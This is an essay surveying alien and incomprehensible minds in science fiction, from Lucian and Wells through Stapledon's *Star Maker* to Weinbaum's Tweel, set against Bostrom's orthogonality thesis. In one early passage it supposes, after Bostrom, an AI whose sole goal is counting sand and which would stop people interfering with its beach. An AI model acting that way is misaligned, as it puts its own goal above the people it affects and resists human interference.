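# Alien and Incomprehensible Minds in Science Fiction, from Stapledon to Blindsight

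## What makes a mind alien, and what fiction had tried before 1930

An alien, in science fiction, is a thinking being from somewhere other than Earth. Most aliens look odd but think much as people do. Since the 1930s, a smaller group of writers has tried to portray minds that do not want, feel, speak or understand as humans do. Their attempts range from the sentient stars of Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937) to the capable visitors that lack consciousness in Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006). Readers still argue over whether such a mind could exist and whether a human author could portray one. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Aliens* ranks conveying an alien way of thinking among the hardest tasks in the genre.

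A radically alien mind solves hard problems but lacks at least one of human-like motives, feelings, concepts or awareness. Such a mind is harder to invent than a strange body. A shopkeeper with six legs and a shell who wants a good price and worries about his daughter still has a human-like mind. A radically alien mind could also belong to a character who looks human.

### Five ways a mind can differ

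Alien minds can differ from ours in senses and speed. A creature might steer by electric fields and finish a long chain of reasoning before a person had finished saying "good morning." Minds can also differ in their concepts and language. Beings who had always lived in open fluid, with no solid objects around them, might never have needed the idea of a countable thing.

A mind may also have different final goals, which are the things it pursues for their own sake. Most people value their children's happiness in this way, but value money as a means to other things. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of an artificial intelligence (AI) whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

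An alien mind may also not belong to a single individual. A group mind is one mind made of many individuals in close communication, as if a hive of bees thought as a whole and no single bee had thoughts of its own. A mind might also lack phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or there being something it is like to be a given creature. A system without it might still plan a campaign and talk its enemies into surrender.

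These do not form a single scale of alienness with humans at one end, though they are easily confused. A bat finds its way by echoes, a sense very foreign to us, yet anyone can understand its hunger. The sand counter's goal is absurd by human standards, but a person who knows the goal can predict much of what the machine will do. It will try to get accurate instruments and to stop people from carting away the beach. Bostrom argues more generally that bizarre goals do not make an agent unpredictable, since an agent that plans well will tend to do whatever serves its goal. A creature that wanted only to eat and keep warm, on the other hand, might baffle us completely if it sorted the world into categories no human shares.

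The five differences are probably not fully independent. Senses presumably shape concepts, and Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complicated goals. But the differences are independent enough that it is worth asking which of them makes an "incomprehensible" alien hard to understand.

Intelligence here means the ability to solve hard problems. In a 2012 paper, Bostrom defines it similarly, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A creature could have plenty of that without any kindness or sense of humor. The paper also states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph.) The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely or easy to build. His Oxford colleague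 Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, credits him with formalizing the idea and defends a narrower version. Writers on AI risk have since relied heavily on the thesis, but it concerns only goals. Someone could accept it and still believe that every intelligent being must be conscious, or must share our idea of number.

Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human motives, feelings or ways of thinking to something that is not human, makes such minds hard to imagine. People do it even to cars, when they say one "doesn't want" to start. They do it partly because the differences they know best are differences between people, which are also the differences novelists learn to portray. Bostrom compares Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, with Benny Hill, the television comedian. The two seem about as different as minds can be, but their brains are nearly identical, and they are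 very close together in the space of all possible minds.

In *Kepler's Error*, the novelist Brian Aldiss (1996) jokes about the same trap. He imagines polar bears who see that they are the cleverest animals in the Arctic and conclude that the rest of the globe must be full of polar bears. They reason logically, but from a single example. Aldiss aimed the joke at the belief that intelligent aliens exist at all, but it applies at least as well to the way people have imagined aliens' characters.

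### People in odd shapes

Stories about the inhabitants of other worlds date back at least to the second century, when Lucian of Samosata wrote the *True History*, a mock travel book in which the armies of the moon and the sun fight over the right to colonize Venus. The troops include mushroom people and dog-faced people who ride flying acorns. Guynes-Vishniac (2019), in *Inventing the Alien in Early Science Fiction*, reads the war as satire on the Roman land grabs of Lucian's own day. Aldiss finds in Lucian a lasting rule that aliens should be mainly unlike humans, but not too unlike them.

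Seventeenth-century authors gave their aliens largely human societies. The moon people in Francis Godwin's *The Man in the Moone* (1638) speak a tonal language, and most are twice as tall as humans. *Little Green Men*, a history of early images of aliens, points out that they are also Christians. They maintain their utopia by sending their misfits to Earth in exchange for human children. In Cyrano de Bergerac's lunar voyage of 1657, the priests of the moon put the traveler on trial for claiming that Earth is a world like theirs. A century later, Miles Wilson described moon dwellers made of metal whose surgeons are plumbers, a joke that depends on the rest of their world being much like England.

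Johannes Kepler came closer to something new. In his *Somnium* (1634), the moon's creatures grow fast, reach a monstrous size and die young. They roam their whole globe during one long lunar day, some of them following the receding water in boats. Kepler was working out how lunar conditions would affect living things, two centuries before Darwin. But the moon dwellers also plan towns and fortifications, and their minds are recognizably human. The chemist Humphry Davy later gave his rose-colored Saturnians "many modes of perception of which you are wholly ignorant," so they at least differ from humans in their senses.

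SF Encyclopedia attributes the sameness to inherited theological and philosophical assumptions and to the lack of any robust idea of how living things adapt. If a creator assigned creatures their places, those on another world would occupy similar places despite looking different.

### Evolution and the first nonhuman minds

Lamarck and then Darwin removed that support. If living things take their form from long adaptation to their surroundings, different surroundings should produce different forms, and there is no obvious reason why this should be true of bodies but not minds. Fear and affection would also be products of adaptation, and would differ on another planet.

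The French astronomer Camille Flammarion did the most to popularize the first half of this idea. He described a world of gentle, sentient trees, and another whose seal-like inhabitants must keep pushing themselves through the atmosphere to breathe. The contents list of his philosophical novel *Lumen* includes "men-plants" and "other senses." In *Urania* (1889), a muse explains the principle to a young astronomer: "Life is earthly on the Earth, Martial on Mars, Saturnian on Saturn." Flammarion was far ahead of other writers such as Milton Worth Ramsey, who published a novel in 1891 whose Venusians differ from us mainly in their clothes.

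Flammarion's aliens have stranger bodies than minds. The muse shows her pupil a race of winged, legless, androgynous beings with heads like dragonflies, who care about hardly anything except scientific research. Flammarion was an astronomer, and these beings are his idea of better people. He thought that all nature obeyed a law of progress, so his aliens tend to be further along the same path of development than we are.

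J.-H. Rosny went further in *Les Xipéhuz*, published in 1887 and 1888. In Mesopotamia, a thousand years before Nineveh and Babylon, a nomad tribe enters a forest clearing and finds a ring of translucent bluish cones, with bronze-colored cylinders and upright slabs beyond them. Each has a dazzling point of light near its base. These Shapes rush the tribe and kill by touch. They hunt down the warriors but largely ignore the women and children, and they stop at an invisible boundary. A sage called Bakhoûn, who believes only what measurement can prove, spends years watching them from a fast horse.

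His notes read like a naturalist's. The Xipéhuz kill every animal they can reach, and he can find no motive, since they burn the carcass to ash and eat none of it. Their boundary moves outward as their numbers grow, a law he can state but not explain. Their changing colors may express feeling, but he never learns to tell an angry shade from a mild one. They talk by tracing characters of light on each other's surfaces, and he makes out a few: a sign they use before an attack, a sign for himself and his horse, a summons, and a call to general assembly. He deciphers none of the rest, which concerns an order of things he calls completely "extra-humain."

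This is an early and quite exact picture of a difference in concepts. Bakhoûn can read the Xipéhuz only where their business overlaps with his. Yet Rosny also gives them friendships and hatreds. Some are taciturn, and others are chatterboxes who interrupt each other. Old ones teach the young and make them repeat a lesson when they get it wrong. Their tactics are also easy to understand. They draw conclusions from evidence just as Bakhoûn does, so he can trick them. He shoots arrow after arrow that falls short, until they believe they know the range of his bow, and then kills one with a bow four times as strong. In *Stories from the Borderland 14*, the translator Scott Nicolay counts them among the first truly alien races in fiction, which seems right for their bodies and half of their conversation, but rather generous for their temperament. When Bakhoûn learns how to destroy them, he grieves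 that the two species cannot both live.

The English novelist H. G. Wells used Darwinian ideas to create a much more famous alien in *The War of the Worlds* (1898). His Martians are little more than heads, four feet across, with sixteen tentacles around the mouth. They have no gut and feed by injecting the blood of living creatures, preferably people, into their own veins. They never sleep, and they reproduce by budding. The narrator is convinced that they pass thoughts to one another without sound or gesture, because he has watched half a dozen of them carry out complicated work in silence.

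The reader learns what the Martians want within a few pages, before any of them appear. Mars is old and cooling, and its oceans have shrunk. Earth, the nearest warmer planet, is green and well watered, and its inhabitants seem to the Martians much as monkeys and lemurs seem to us. Moving here is their only escape from extinction. In case readers find this monstrous, the narrator claims that European settlers exterminated the Tasmanians within fifty years, and asks what right we have to complain. (Colonization devastated the Aboriginal Tasmanians but did not wipe them out, and their descendants are alive today.) Guynes-Vishniac describes the Martians as seemingly untethered to human ideas of morality. The comparison with Tasmania suggests otherwise, because the Martians are doing what the British had done, and have a better reason, since their survival depends on it.

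Part of the explanation is that Wells was using Darwin's theory of evolution. As Bostrom remarks, we can expect an evolved alien to have motives related to food, temperature, injury and offspring, because evolution works on those things. Darwin's theory meant that aliens did not need humanlike bodies, but it also implied that their minds would have motives shared by every animal.

In one passage Wells does try to imagine a strange mind. His narrator argues that much of human mood comes from digestion and much of human passion from sex, and the Martians have neither digestion nor sex. He suggests that they may descend from beings like us, whose brains and hands grew while the rest of the body dwindled, and that a brain without a body would lack the "emotional substratum" of a human being. Wells is making a serious argument that intelligence can exist without feeling, and he supplies a mechanism.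 But the narrator expects the result to be "a more selfish intelligence," and selfishness is a familiar human trait. The first page of the novel also has the Martians regarding the Earth with envy, which is odd for minds so free of emotion.

Three years later, Wells (1901) took a different approach in *The First Men in the Moon*. The physicist Cavor and the businessman Bedford find the moon full of Selenites, insect-like beings that, like ants, take many forms within one species. Cavor is optimistic about talking to them because he assumes that all minds share some concepts. He proposes to start from Euclid, with the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, because he thinks geometry must underlie "all conceivable mental existences."

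Wells's Selenites shape each citizen for one job. When they want a mathematician, teachers suppress every other interest the child shows, and his brain swells at the expense of the rest of him. Eventually his "one delight", apart from food and rest, is using his mathematical ability. Wells changes what the alien wants as well as how it looks. But this takes training and surgery, which suggests that an untreated Selenite would have wanted other things too.

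Wells's Selenites live in castes and in perfect order under the Grand Lunar, an enormous brain who governs them and is appalled to learn that Earth has no equivalent. In *Organism and Superorganism*, Matthew Wraith shows that this central ruler keeps their society from being a group mind, and he argues that Wells could not quite believe in thinking without a center. Biologists of the time, however, were starting to wonder whether an insect colony might have a mind that no single insect possessed. Maurice Maeterlinck wrote in 1901 of a "spirit of the hive" that decides when the bees will swarm, and in 1911 William Morton Wheeler treated the ant colony as an organism.

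American popular magazines adopted the monsters but little of the speculation. Edgar Rice Burroughs supplied the other model in 1912 with *A Princess of Mars*, whose Martians are nearly human, some of them very good-looking. Guynes-Vishniac places Burroughs and Wells at opposite ends of early science fiction's range of aliens and observes that the difference is largely physical. In the space adventures of the late 1920s, an alien's anatomy often indicated its morals. SF Encyclopedia reports that spiders and octopuses were reliably wicked, while the meek and helpful races tended to look like people, mammals or birds. In Edmond Hamilton's "Locked Worlds" (1929), giant spiders have driven the bird-people into exile and plan to conquer the Earth.

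## Stapledon's catalogue of minds, 1930 to 1947

Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950) was an English philosopher who took up fiction in his forties and had no connection with the American magazines. He wrote in *Star Maker* (1937) that the book was "remarkably bad" if judged as a novel, and that it was "no novel at all." It has hardly any plot and describes one kind of mind after another. For nearly all of them, Stapledon first works out what the creature is made of and then how it thinks.

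Stapledon had already tried this method in *Last and First Men* (1930), a history of the next two billion years in which eighteen human species succeed one another. Its Martians are clouds of specks too small to see under a microscope. No speck is properly alive on its own, but radio signals join the specks of each cloud into one body with one mind. The Martians come to Earth for water. Having no fixed shape themselves, they revere anything rigid, especially diamonds. This reverence makes sense only for a creature with a body like theirs, whereas the envy of Wells's Martians could be found in any empire. They are also slow to believe that a solid, separate animal like a human can think.

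*Star Maker* begins on a hill in England, where a man troubled by his marriage and the state of the world finds himself leaving his body and then the Earth. He expects any intelligent beings to be incomprehensible, perhaps "huge spiders or creeping jellies," but one of the first things he finds is a rusty plough. He learns to enter other creatures' minds by telepathy, seeing through their eyes and following much of their thought, and some of his hosts join him on his travels. At first the travelers can reach only races going through the same crisis as Europe in 1937, when machines, class conflict and nationalism had outrun people's ability to live together. Stapledon tells the reader that the early worlds are therefore a biased sample.

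### Tasters, living ships and partners

The people of the Other Earth have greenish hair, mouths like spouts, and ears that open into their nostrils. They see color poorly and have no music. But they taste with their hands and feet as well as their mouths, so they taste the soil, the rocks and every plant they crush when they walk barefoot. The Nation's *Olaf Stapledon's Cosmology of Peace* notes that they broadcast tastes and smells by radio.

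The Other Men's language grew out of their sense of taste. Where we call a person brilliant, they say "tasty." Their word for "lucid" once described a taste trail that hunters could easily follow, and their word for "complexity" is "many-flavoured," from the muddle of tastes around a drinking pool. Stapledon cleverly shows how senses might shape concepts, but each of these words has an English equivalent, so the Other Men have reached our ideas by a different route. They also share our prejudices. Each country treats one flavor as the mark of the true race, most citizens fake that flavor, and a rich family with a bitter-sweet child can buy "an honorary salting" from the state.

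The nautiloids live on a giant planet where gravity would pin any large land animal to the ground. Water can support more bulk, and a shellfish that drifted after its food has evolved into a living clipper ship, larger than any whale, with muscles to work its sails. It steers by a magnetic sense, tastes the currents along its flanks and hears the shape of the sea floor from echoes. Stapledon describes how this body feels from the inside, including the strain on its masts in a hurricane. The nautiloids' minds are more familiar, and their society resembles Europe in the 1930s. Mothers bear young on both sides of their bodies, and society raises those born on the port side as masters and those born on the starboard side as workers. Then scientists discover that only upbringing separates the castes, and revolution follows.

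Biology matters more in the symbiotic race, which consists of two species. The fish-like ichthyoids and the spider-like arachnoids nearly exterminated each other before some of them learned to cooperate. Ages later, each arachnoid, about the size of a chimpanzee, rides in a hollow behind its ichthyoid's skull, and the two exchange hormones through a membrane. They keep separate minds, but neither stays sane for long without the other. The arachnoids are better at experiment and handiwork, the ichthyoids at theory, music and mysticism, and couples usually sign their books together.

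Every adult has lived closely with a member of the other species, so the race gets through its period of tribal war quickly. The arachnoids then discover fire on the islands, where the ichthyoids cannot follow. Industry makes the arachnoids rich and the ichthyoids useless to them, and the two species go to war. During the war, some individuals secretly cross the lines to look for new partners. The highest value of the society they finally build is mutual understanding, which they already knew from living with their partners.

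### How a flock thinks

Stapledon spreads the brain of each flock mind over the whole flock, because no single member could carry a brain of human size. On a planet with strong gravity and huge tides that keep flooding the land, flying is an advantage, but nothing much bigger than a sparrow can get off the ground.

Each bird sends and receives radio waves, which work across the flock as nerve signals do in a human brain. Each small brain responds to the pattern around it and adds to it, and the whole pattern is the thinking of a single mind. The flock must stay within about a cubic mile. If a storm carries some birds out of range, they lose contact and become very simple animals whose one instinct is to rejoin the flock.

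Unlike Wells's Selenites, the flock needs no ruler, because Stapledon modelled it on the brain, in which no single cell does the thinking. His physics is also more plausible than it looks. A flock of this size need not think slowly, because a radio signal crosses a mile in about five millionths of a second, while a nerve impulse takes roughly a thousandth of a second to cross a human head. However, he never explains how so many birds can transmit at once without interfering with each other's signals.

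Because a flock can fall apart, the flocks think hard about what holds a self together. Neighboring flocks can interfere with each other's signals, as radio stations do, so each flock guards against losing itself in a crowd, and mystical nationalism never takes hold. Two flocks court by flying through each other. In a war between individualists and a party that wants to merge everyone into a world-mind, the merging party transmits so powerfully that its enemies' minds dissolve, and many of their birds join new flocks.

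On other planets the units are insects, and each nest is one mind. The mind is no more aware of its routine farming and building than a person is of digestion. The insects doing this work are conscious of it but don't know its purpose. Because new insects replace those that die, the mind can live indefinitely, and its earliest memories fade into a time before it was intelligent. It has no children. When one group of swarms conquers another and fails to impose its culture, the narrator wonders whether the conquerors would have done better if there had been a younger generation to indoctrinate.

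Stapledon's account of the flock was the most careful account of a group mind that fiction had yet produced. But the flock's emotions hardly differ from a human's. It feels anger, fear, hunger and love, and the narrator calls it "a very human thing."

### Plant men and minds made of worlds

The plant men come closer to a real difference in values, because photosynthesis changes each one's attitude to good and evil. They live on a small, hot planet that has lost its air, and they have leafy crests, three eyes, and ears in their feet, since sound travels only through the ground. At night they work, argue and run machines. By day each one attaches himself to his own root, spreads his leaves and falls into a trance, unaware of anything except sunlight. In this state he calmly enjoys reviewing his own and everyone else's conduct without judging any of it, but after dark he goes back to praising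 and blaming.

Industry upsets the balance. Chemists learn to make the products of photosynthesis, which people inject every morning so they can work through the day, and factories use the discarded roots as raw material. The population becomes busy and miserable. Later it gives up not only its daytime work but also its active nights. Nobody repairs the leaks in the system that keeps the planet's water and gases from escaping, and the plant men die out. Stapledon recognizes that an intelligent species whose body rewards it with ecstasy for standing still might not look after itself.

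The next minds up the scale depend on telepathy. Once the members of a race trust and know one another well enough, they can wake up as a single world-mind. Each member remains a complete person, unlike a bird that has strayed from its flock. The narrator knows this because his own party of travelers has become such a mind. He calls it both "I" and "we," and says that its members are distinct when they love and identical when they know or worship. He does not know whether it has one stream of experience or many identical ones, and suspects that the question is meaningless.

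World-minds join into larger ones. A mind whose body is a whole planetary system perceives everything its many races perceive, and it has friendships and quarrels with other systems. The mind of the galaxy is above these system-minds. These communities value insight most and variety second. The leading worlds want ten thousand times as many minds as the galaxy already has, because they believe a great mind needs different kinds of worlds just as a brain needs different kinds of cells.

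### Stars that obey physics on purpose

The galactic society then tries to send a star, planets and all, to a neighboring galaxy. The star explodes and destroys its worlds. Other stars then explode, against all the known laws of physics, and all of them have planets. Old stars begin to throw out plumes of burning gas that sweep around as the stars turn. If a plume misses some of the planets, it gradually shifts into line with their orbits and burns them too. The eruptions seem to last until everything around the star is dead. Some worlds begin to suspect that the stars are alive and are getting rid of vermin.

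Stapledon describes a living star's body as layers woven from currents of glowing gas. The innermost living layer digests energy from the core, the next serves as a brain, and the outermost senses starlight, cosmic rays and the pull of other bodies. The star cannot see its own light, but it sees other stars against a darkness tinged by cosmic rays with a color no human can imagine.

A star's voluntary movements are hard to recognize because they are the ordinary movements that astronomers study. Stapledon uses the principle of least action. A body's action is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over every moment of a trip. Of all the paths a body might take between two places in a given time, it generally follows the one with the smallest action. (Strictly, it follows one where a slight change of path makes almost no difference to the total.) The usual laws of motion follow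 from this rule. Astronomers use it to describe what bodies do, but Stapledon's stars feel it as the rule of a dance. A star senses the pull of its neighbors and deliberately takes the most economical course, with the attention of a driver on a winding road.

A star always chooses correctly, so measurements cannot detect its will. Stars also affect each other's development by telepathy, but physicists cannot detect that either, because they derived their laws from stars that were already doing it. No one has evidence of a mind until the planets drive the stars to break their own rules.

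This makes the idea almost impossible to test on an undisturbed star. Long and Osborne, who chaired a British Interplanetary Society symposium on Stapledon, describe a paper by Greg Matloff that proposed conscious stars as an alternative to dark matter, as a philosophical speculation. Matloff's stars would adjust their own speed around the galaxy. Astronomers could in principle detect those adjustments, but the same test would not work on Stapledon's stars, which normally move as physics predicts.

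The stars and the planets each fail to see that the other has a mind. When planets push the stars off course, the stars think they have gone mad or sinned. The two finally make contact through another galaxy's mediation and a shared feeling for formal beauty, though the planets never learn why the stars' movements seem so right to the stars. Stapledon warns that even the words "thought" and "desire" are probably "grossly anthropomorphic" when applied to stars. He then gives them shame, guilty secrets and familiar politics, with a war party and a peace party, though his account of their movements is one of the strangest ideas in the book.

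In *Star Maker* (1937), Stapledon described flame-like "salamanders" that live as parasites on stars and sometimes become intelligent. In *The Flames* (1947), a similar creature appears in an English fireplace. Its kind came from the sun, left it with the material that formed the planets, and have lain dormant in rock ever since. One wakes when a man named Cass puts a stone on the fire. It needs heat to live, so it wants somewhere hot for its people and offers their spiritual insight in exchange. Cass cannot tell whether it means a partnership or a takeover of human minds. He mostly has to rely on what the flame tells him, whereas the narrator of *Star Maker* can usually look inside a creature and see what it wants.

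### Nebulae and the cosmic mind

The oldest minds in *Star Maker* are the nebulae, the clouds of gas that existed before the stars. Waves of faint radiation carry their thoughts, and the nebulae are so large that they don't notice a thousand years passing. Each can feel only the currents in its own body and the influence of other nebulae. They talk by gravity and slow pulses of light, and a message takes thousands of years to spell out and millions to arrive.

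The nebulae long for union with each other and with the source they came from. But the universe is expanding, so each reply takes longer than the last, which leaves them lonely. The older ones then develop a kind of rash. Newborn stars, which appear as small knots of fire, spread through the body and eventually cause stupor and death.

Telepathy eventually joins many galaxies into a cosmic mind, in which the narrator takes part. It feels the galaxies drift as a person feels an arm swing. By the time the mind matures, the stars have gone out, and it depends mostly on swarms of worms and insects that live inside the stars' hollowed remains. Above all, it wants to meet whatever made it.

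### One aim for every mind

Few later books match *Star Maker* for its range of bodies and senses, but its minds differ much less in what they want. Ships, fish, flocks and plants all struggle toward a peaceful world community, and then toward an understanding of the universe and the right attitude to it. *The Nation* calls this a "sociological convergence" on the crisis that Stapledon saw around him in 1937. But the convergence extends well beyond politics. The stars want to dance well and to understand the cosmos, and the nebulae want to return to their source. When the stars and planets make peace, they take up what Stapledon calls "the ultimate purpose of all awakened minds," which he says such minds inevitably adopt because it belongs to their deepest nature.

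The biased sample cannot explain all of this, since the travelers meet the stars and nebulae after they have outgrown their early limits. Near the end the narrator glimpses other universes, whose inhabitants remember, reason and feel in ways he cannot describe. Even there he recognizes one thing, the joy with which they meet their fate. A skeptic could reply that he recognizes only what he shares, and would miss everything else. Stapledon does mention, in one sentence, universes that ended in a chaos of mutually unintelligible societies, each devoted to a single ideal and hostile to the rest.

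The "mad" worlds are a better reason to read Stapledon as an early believer that goals are independent of intelligence. These worlds have communal minds and far more than human intelligence, and they use both to spread their culture across the galaxy. When some worlds resist by gently taking their invaders' minds apart, the mad empires start blowing up suns. They consider themselves sane and virtuous, and the narrator, who has been inside their minds, is often unsure which side is right. They use great intelligence to pursue a terrible goal, which is possible under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

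Stapledon treats it as an illness, however. The most advanced of the mad worlds are themselves obsessed with community and insight, so their goal is a distorted form of the common one. The descendants of the symbiotic race find a "sane but dormant core" in each individual and wake it by telepathy. The cure is mostly a disaster, because beings bred for conquest now see, and never stop seeing, a better life that they cannot live. Many of their worlds sink into barbarism or commit suicide.

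This is somewhat circular. In *Star Maker*, an "awakened" mind has both intelligence and moral insight, so a brilliant race without moral insight counts as insane and is no exception to the rule that all awakened minds share one purpose. Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out moral insight, and by that definition the mad worlds are intelligent but have different goals.

The narrator's final vision explains this agreement. The creator of our universe planned its spiritual climax first, then shaped the biology and physics to lead up to it. Stapledon has evolution determine bodies and senses, but he brings back a creator to determine the aim. This makes him closer to Flammarion, with his universal law of progress, than to anyone who thinks intelligence and goals vary independently.

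### The Star Maker

The creator, the Star Maker, is harder to fit into this scheme. It has no body and stands outside time as its creatures know it, so it can see the whole history of a universe at once. The cosmic mind expects to meet a loving God and be his bride. Instead it finds an artist reviewing a finished work, pleased with parts of it, aware of its flaws, and already eager to begin another.

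The Star Maker uses its creatures to sharpen its own awareness. When the first creatures able to suffer fight to the death, it watches "with almost diabolical glee." It makes one universe with a heaven and a hell, and the hell soon fills. Even its last and greatest work contains beings who suffer without consolation. The narrator protests that the creature, which loves, is nobler than a creator that does not. Then he is ashamed, and decides that virtue in a creator differs from virtue in a creature.

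The Star Maker is a supreme intelligence whose final goal is not the good of anyone else, but its motives are easy to follow. It is curious, gets dissatisfied with its old work, and learns from its mistakes, much as a human artist does. Stapledon concedes that the picture is "almost childishly anthropomorphic." The Star Maker's aim also overlaps with that of its creatures, because in universe after universe it tries to produce community and lucid minds. The narrator responds to its cruelty with worship, and never settles on the simpler conclusion that something can be immensely intelligent and not good. Aldiss, in a foreword that Long and Osborne quote, remarks that scientific readers mistrust the book's reverence, while religious ones shrink from a creator who has no need of love.

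### Readers who used it

Stapledon's influence is clearest on the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. Long and Osborne quote him as saying of *Last and First Men*, "No other book had a greater influence on my life." In 1948 Clarke invited Stapledon to lecture to the British Interplanetary Society on the ethics of space travel, intelligent life on other worlds and telepathic communication. In Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), the last human children merge into a group mind.

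One sentence in *Star Maker* describes a galaxy that has dimmed because every inhabited system has surrounded its sun with "a gauze of light traps" to collect its energy. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that astronomers look for the waste heat of such structures, now called Dyson spheres. The Nation reports that he credited the novel with the idea. Long and Osborne trace the idea further back, to the scientist J. D. Bernal, whom Stapledon thanks in his preface for some ideas about artificial planets.

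The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges wrote a prologue for the 1965 Spanish translation of *Star Maker*. Stanisław Lem discussed both of Stapledon's major books at length in *Fantastyka i futurologia* (1970), his study of science fiction. Nine years earlier, Lem had published *Solaris*, a novel about an alien mind that nobody manages to understand. Both men clearly read Stapledon with care, but that is weaker evidence of influence than Clarke's own testimony.

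## Campbell's challenge and the American magazines, 1934 to 1950

In July 1934, three years before *Star Maker*, the American pulp magazine *Wonder Stories* published Stanley G. Weinbaum's first science fiction story, "A Martian Odyssey". Its hero has to communicate with an alien using pebbles, pointing and a drawing on the ground, whereas Stapledon's narrator mostly learns what aliens think by telepathy.

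### Tweel's words and sums

Dick Jarvis, the chemist on the first expedition to Mars, crashes his small rocket and starts walking the eight hundred miles back to his ship. On the first evening he finds a mass of black tentacles trying to eat something like an ostrich. He steps in mainly because the victim has a little black bag around its neck, so it is probably intelligent or tame. The two become friends, and Jarvis tries to learn its name.

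When Jarvis points at himself and says "Dick," the Martian at once says "Tick." Jarvis has much more trouble learning the Martian's words. The Martian calls himself something like "Tweel," then "P-p-p-proot," then sixteen other things. Jarvis tries rock, star, tree and fire, and never hears a sound keep its meaning for two minutes. Tweel seems to find it very funny that an English word should mean the same thing twice in a row, or that "rock" should cover both a pebble and an outcrop. Jarvis wonders whether Tweel's language lacks general terms, as he wrongly believes some human languages do, but he drops the idea and decides that the two of them don't think alike. Weinbaum never explains what Tweel's words refer to.

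Arithmetic works immediately, much as Wells's Cavor had hoped geometry would on the moon. Jarvis shows with pebbles that two and two make four, and Tweel replies that three and three make six. Jarvis draws the sun and the four inner planets, and Tweel adds the two moons of Mars and the moon of the Earth. Jarvis concludes that Tweel's people have telescopes. He argues that Mercury is invisible to the naked eye from Mars, and that someone who had never heard of it would have taken the second planet for the Earth. The argument is weaker than he thinks, because he had already shown Tweel which planet was Mars and the Earth is the next one in, but Tweel can clearly read a map of the solar system.

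Jarvis tries to explain that he comes from Earth. Tweel points at his own middle and at the star Arcturus, at his head and at Spica, and at his feet and half a dozen other stars. He then leaps seventy-five feet into the air and lands on his beak in the center of the sun Jarvis has drawn in the sand. Jarvis repeats the explanation and Tweel does the same thing, but nobody ever finds out why.

Tweel picks up six or seven English words and combines them with sums to describe the other inhabitants of Mars. When Jarvis asks whether people built a row of small pyramids, Tweel rubs his stomach and answers, "No one-one-two. No two-two-four." Jarvis decides that Tweel's brain is in his stomach, and takes him to mean that the builder cannot reason. Later they meet a predator that shows its victims whatever they most desire, and Jarvis sees a woman he knows from New York. Tweel shoots it and explains,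 "You one-one-two, he one-one-two," meaning that the beast knew what Jarvis was thinking. Tweel says yes to one-one-two and no to two-two-four when describing the barrel-shaped creatures in a mud city. Jarvis thinks this means that they are intelligent in a way that our logic does not cover, but he admits that Tweel may only have meant that they are dim and can do easy sums but not harder ones.

"One-one-two" shifts slightly in meaning, from the power to reason to a particular thought. That fits a speaker who laughs at fixed meanings, though Weinbaum may not have planned it. All the translations are Jarvis's own, and the expedition's captain, who hears the story afterwards, insists that Tweel is "daffy." But Tweel is right about the predator, and also that the pyramid builder is a kind of living rock, although he has apparently never seen one before.

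Weinbaum changed how his Martian, Tweel, thinks and speaks, but Tweel's loyalty is entirely human. He could cross the plain in a few hours, but stays at walking pace to keep Jarvis company. When enemies corner them against a mound that Tweel could easily jump over, he refuses to leave, and Jarvis tells him, "You're a man!"

### Bricks and carts

The pyramid builder probably has no purpose, though it appears to have one, and Jarvis calls it "just a mechanism." It is a big grey cask with one arm, a mouth and a pointed tail, and no eyes or ears. Every ten minutes it takes a brick out of its mouth and sets it down. Jarvis has followed its empty pyramids for most of a day, from six inches high to ten feet, and guesses that the oldest date back half a million years. Jarvis, a chemist, explains that the creature lives on silicon. Our bodies give off carbon dioxide, a gas, but its waste is silicon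 dioxide, a solid that comes out as bricks. When the bricks have walled it in, it moves along and starts again.

Jarvis ranks the barrel creatures as the strangest minds he met, "if they are minds." Each has four legs, four arms, a ring of eyes and a drumhead on top that it uses to speak. They rush out of their city with empty carts and come back with stones, sand and bits of plant, which they dump under a huge wheel that grinds it all to powder. Now and then one of them calmly pushes itself under the wheel, and another takes over its cart. Machines in the corridors turn their wheels and produce nothing that Jarvis can see.

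Jarvis greets one with "We are friends," and soon every creature that passes is booming the phrase at him, including some that never heard him speak. After one tweaks his nose, they all add "Ouch!" He wonders whether they are parts of a single organism, but never finds out. When about twenty of them turn on the visitors, others carrying full loads hurry past, inches away, without taking notice. Tweel sets fire to one load, and the creature pushing it keeps going at the same speed.

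Jarvis found these beings the least comprehensible, but the ending makes one of their motives easy to understand. They attacked him because he had stolen a glowing crystal that stood beyond the wheel and healed diseased flesh. In the last lines he takes it out of his pocket and admits that it "started the fight."

According to the SF Encyclopedia, Weinbaum conveyed alien habits of thought far better than anyone before him. Rosny is a fair rival, but his sage only watches the Xipéhuz, whereas Jarvis and Tweel have to cooperate. In Weinbaum's "The Lotus Eaters" (April 1935), a married couple exploring the night side of Venus meet mobile plants with a collective mind, which learn English within a few hours. The plants are brilliant but dying out, because they cannot defend themselves against much stupider animals. Alan Brown's *Quality Over Quantity* (2017), a review of Weinbaum's stories, describes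 the explorers starting to slip into the same passive frame of mind. Weinbaum separated intelligence from the drive to stay alive, as Stapledon later did less sharply with his plant men. Weinbaum died of lung cancer in December 1935.

### Who said "not like a man"?

In September 1937 the publisher Street & Smith made John W. Campbell editor of *Astounding*, a rival magazine. Campbell had a physics degree and was known for stories about enormous space battles. The same encyclopedia's *Campbell, John W, Jr* describes how he fed ideas to new writers, and by 1939 he had discovered Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein, Theodore Sturgeon and A. E. van Vogt. He reportedly made a demand of his authors that became famous: "Write me a creature who thinks as well as a man ..."

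It is hard to establish when he said this, or whether he used those words. In *Help with John W. Campbell quote*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one reader searched at length and could trace the line back only to 1977, when Sturgeon attributed it to Campbell in his introduction to an American edition of the Strugatsky brothers' *Roadside Picnic*. Another reader remembered it from Asimov's introduction to *The Best of Stanley G. Weinbaum* (1974). That appears to be the earliest printed version anyone has found, and it was published three years after Campbell's death in 1971.

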